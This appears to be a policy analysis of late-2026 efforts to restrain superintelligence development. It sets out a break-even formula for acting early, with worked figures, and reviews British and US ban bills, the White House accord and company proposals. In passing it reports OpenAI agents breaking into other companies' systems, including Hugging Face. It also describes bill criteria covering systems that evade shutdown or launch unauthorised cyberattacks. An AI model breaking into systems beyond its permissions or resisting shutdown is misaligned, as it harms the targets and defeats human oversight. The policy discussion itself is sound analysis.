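Governments usually act after something alarms them. OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and within ten weeks British and American legislators had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, the United States and China had agreed to talk, and the White House had announced an accord with six technology companies. More than 70 British parliamentarians called for a ban three days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Miotti takes this as proof that politics can move very fast.

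It did move fast, but none of these steps obliged any company to stop anything. Signing a letter or a voluntary accord takes much less political will than closing a data centre. A worse incident might produce stronger laws, but the incident that finally persuades governments could involve a system they can no longer stop. Waiting for a warning is reasonable for people who expect several survivable ones, but not for those who expect the first serious failure to leave no chance of recovery.

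Agreements may also weaken with age, which is a reason not to sign too soon. Plan A gives its deal a 48 per cent chance of failing or weakening badly within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6 per cent a year, and a deal signed three years before it was needed would have about an 18 per cent chance of having failed or weakened badly by then.

But a deal signed at the last moment might not work yet, and its inspectors would have no practice. Some agreements also grow stronger. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Even a failed agreement could leave governments a register of chips to use in the next one.

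### A break-even rule

The choice comes down to a comparison. Acting early pays when

p × L × (s₁ − s₀) > C.

Here p is the chance that somebody starts a project that will end in catastrophe unless others stop it, and L is the loss from that catastrophe. The chance of stopping the project is s₁ if governments act early and s₀ if they wait. C is the extra cost of acting early.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Valuing each life at $1 million, which is far below what American regulators use, makes the loss $8,000 trillion. Let p be 10 per cent, and suppose that acting three years earlier raises the chance of stopping the project by 5 percentage points. The expected benefit is then

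0.10 × $8,000 trillion × 0.05 = $40 trillion.

If the early rule costs 1 per cent of the world's output, roughly $120 trillion a year, in each of the three years, C is $3.6 trillion and acting early is clearly worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if p were as low as 0.9 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing each input in turn.

| Case | p | Gain in the chance of stopping it | Expected benefit | Extra cost | Does acting early pay? |
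|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% | 5 points | $40 trillion | $3.6 trillion | Yes |
| The danger is remote | 0.1% | 5 points | $0.4 trillion | $3.6 trillion | No |
| Delay is very costly | 10% | 5 points | $40 trillion | $54 trillion | No |
| Prepared governments can wait safely | 10% | 0.4 points | $3.2 trillion | $3.6 trillion | No |
| Restraint hands the lead to a less careful rival | 10% | −2 points | −$16 trillion | $3.6 trillion | No |

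If the delay is very costly, the rule costs 10 per cent of world output for three years and postpones medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. The total loss is $36 trillion in output and 18 million lives, worth another $18 trillion at the same value of $1 million per life.

MIRI and ControlAI would call the starting assumptions far too cautious. They think p is much higher and governments that wait will have little chance of stopping anything. The Institute for Progress is unsure about p and hopes preparation will make waiting fairly safe. Amodei takes the danger seriously but thinks stopping would help authoritarian states, so he would expect the gain from a one-sided halt to be negative. The Trump administration shares that worry, but it appears to think the danger is smaller, and it puts more weight on the cost.

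What matters most is whether a measure raises or lowers the chance of stopping the project. If the loss, L, is large enough, it justifies any measure that raises this chance, however slightly, but a larger L only makes a measure that lowers the chance worse. The argument people sometimes make, that extinction would be so bad that any precaution is justified, therefore holds only for measures that raise the chance. Estimates of the loss can't settle the dispute with people who think that restraint would put a less careful developer in front.

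The rule also shows why preparation has more supporters than a halt. The testing body's proposed budget comes to $840 million over ten years. If p is 10 per cent, the spending would pay for itself if it raised the chance of stopping a catastrophe by about 0.0001 percentage points. Even if p is 0.1 per cent, an increase of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. Someone who rejects every other early measure could still accept this one, unless they expected the new institutions to be misused.

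If governments wait, they may learn that the danger is unreal and that they don't need the regime. The simple rule leaves out the value of this chance, which belongs in C. That value is smaller if an early rule is easy to repeal, which is why Collingridge preferred decisions that people can correct. A rule that expires after two years unless legislators renew it does less harm if it is mistaken than a permanent one, though developers might wait for it to expire.

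### Rules and talks in December 2026

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. It would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). The government says a ban is not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The Commons scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support. The Welsh MP Ben Lake also called for binding rules and an international agreement in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026).

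In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This is stricter than MIRI's draft, which would let owners train their existing models a little further.

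Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous systems. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists the warning signs that would bring a system under the ban, including evading shutdown, launching unauthorised cyberattacks and improving itself. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

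Both versions of the bill are still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants them to take up a pause and a ban on the new Congress's first day. But the president could veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote to override him, such a law is unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

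| Measure | Status | Effect on a project already running |
|---|---|---|
| British superintelligence bill | Lacks government support | Would forbid further work in Britain on a superintelligent system |
| Sanders-Casar bills | In committee | Would stop large training runs and could shut down finished systems |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | No legal effect |
| US-China dialogue | Agreed in September, with a channel for reporting incidents | None unless it leads to an agreement |
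| Amodei's principles | Proposal of 30 November | Would let the government block training or use |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Proposal of 30 November | Unclear, because OpenAI leaves enforcement open |

The Sanders-Casar legislation would do the most to stop existing projects, because most of the largest ones are in the United States. It could not reach a Chinese project, though it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The British bill could affect Google DeepMind's work in London, but Google could move that work abroad.

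Companies have agreed to outside auditors and internal controls under the White House accord, but they can withdraw. Amodei welcomes the accord but still wants a law, because a single company that broke its promises could endanger the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

Existing binding rules mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use internally. According to the Institute for Progress, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. The EU's duties for existing models set no limit on capabilities. The recent interruptions to frontier training were the companies'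 own decisions. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, and Anthropic will decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training the next one.
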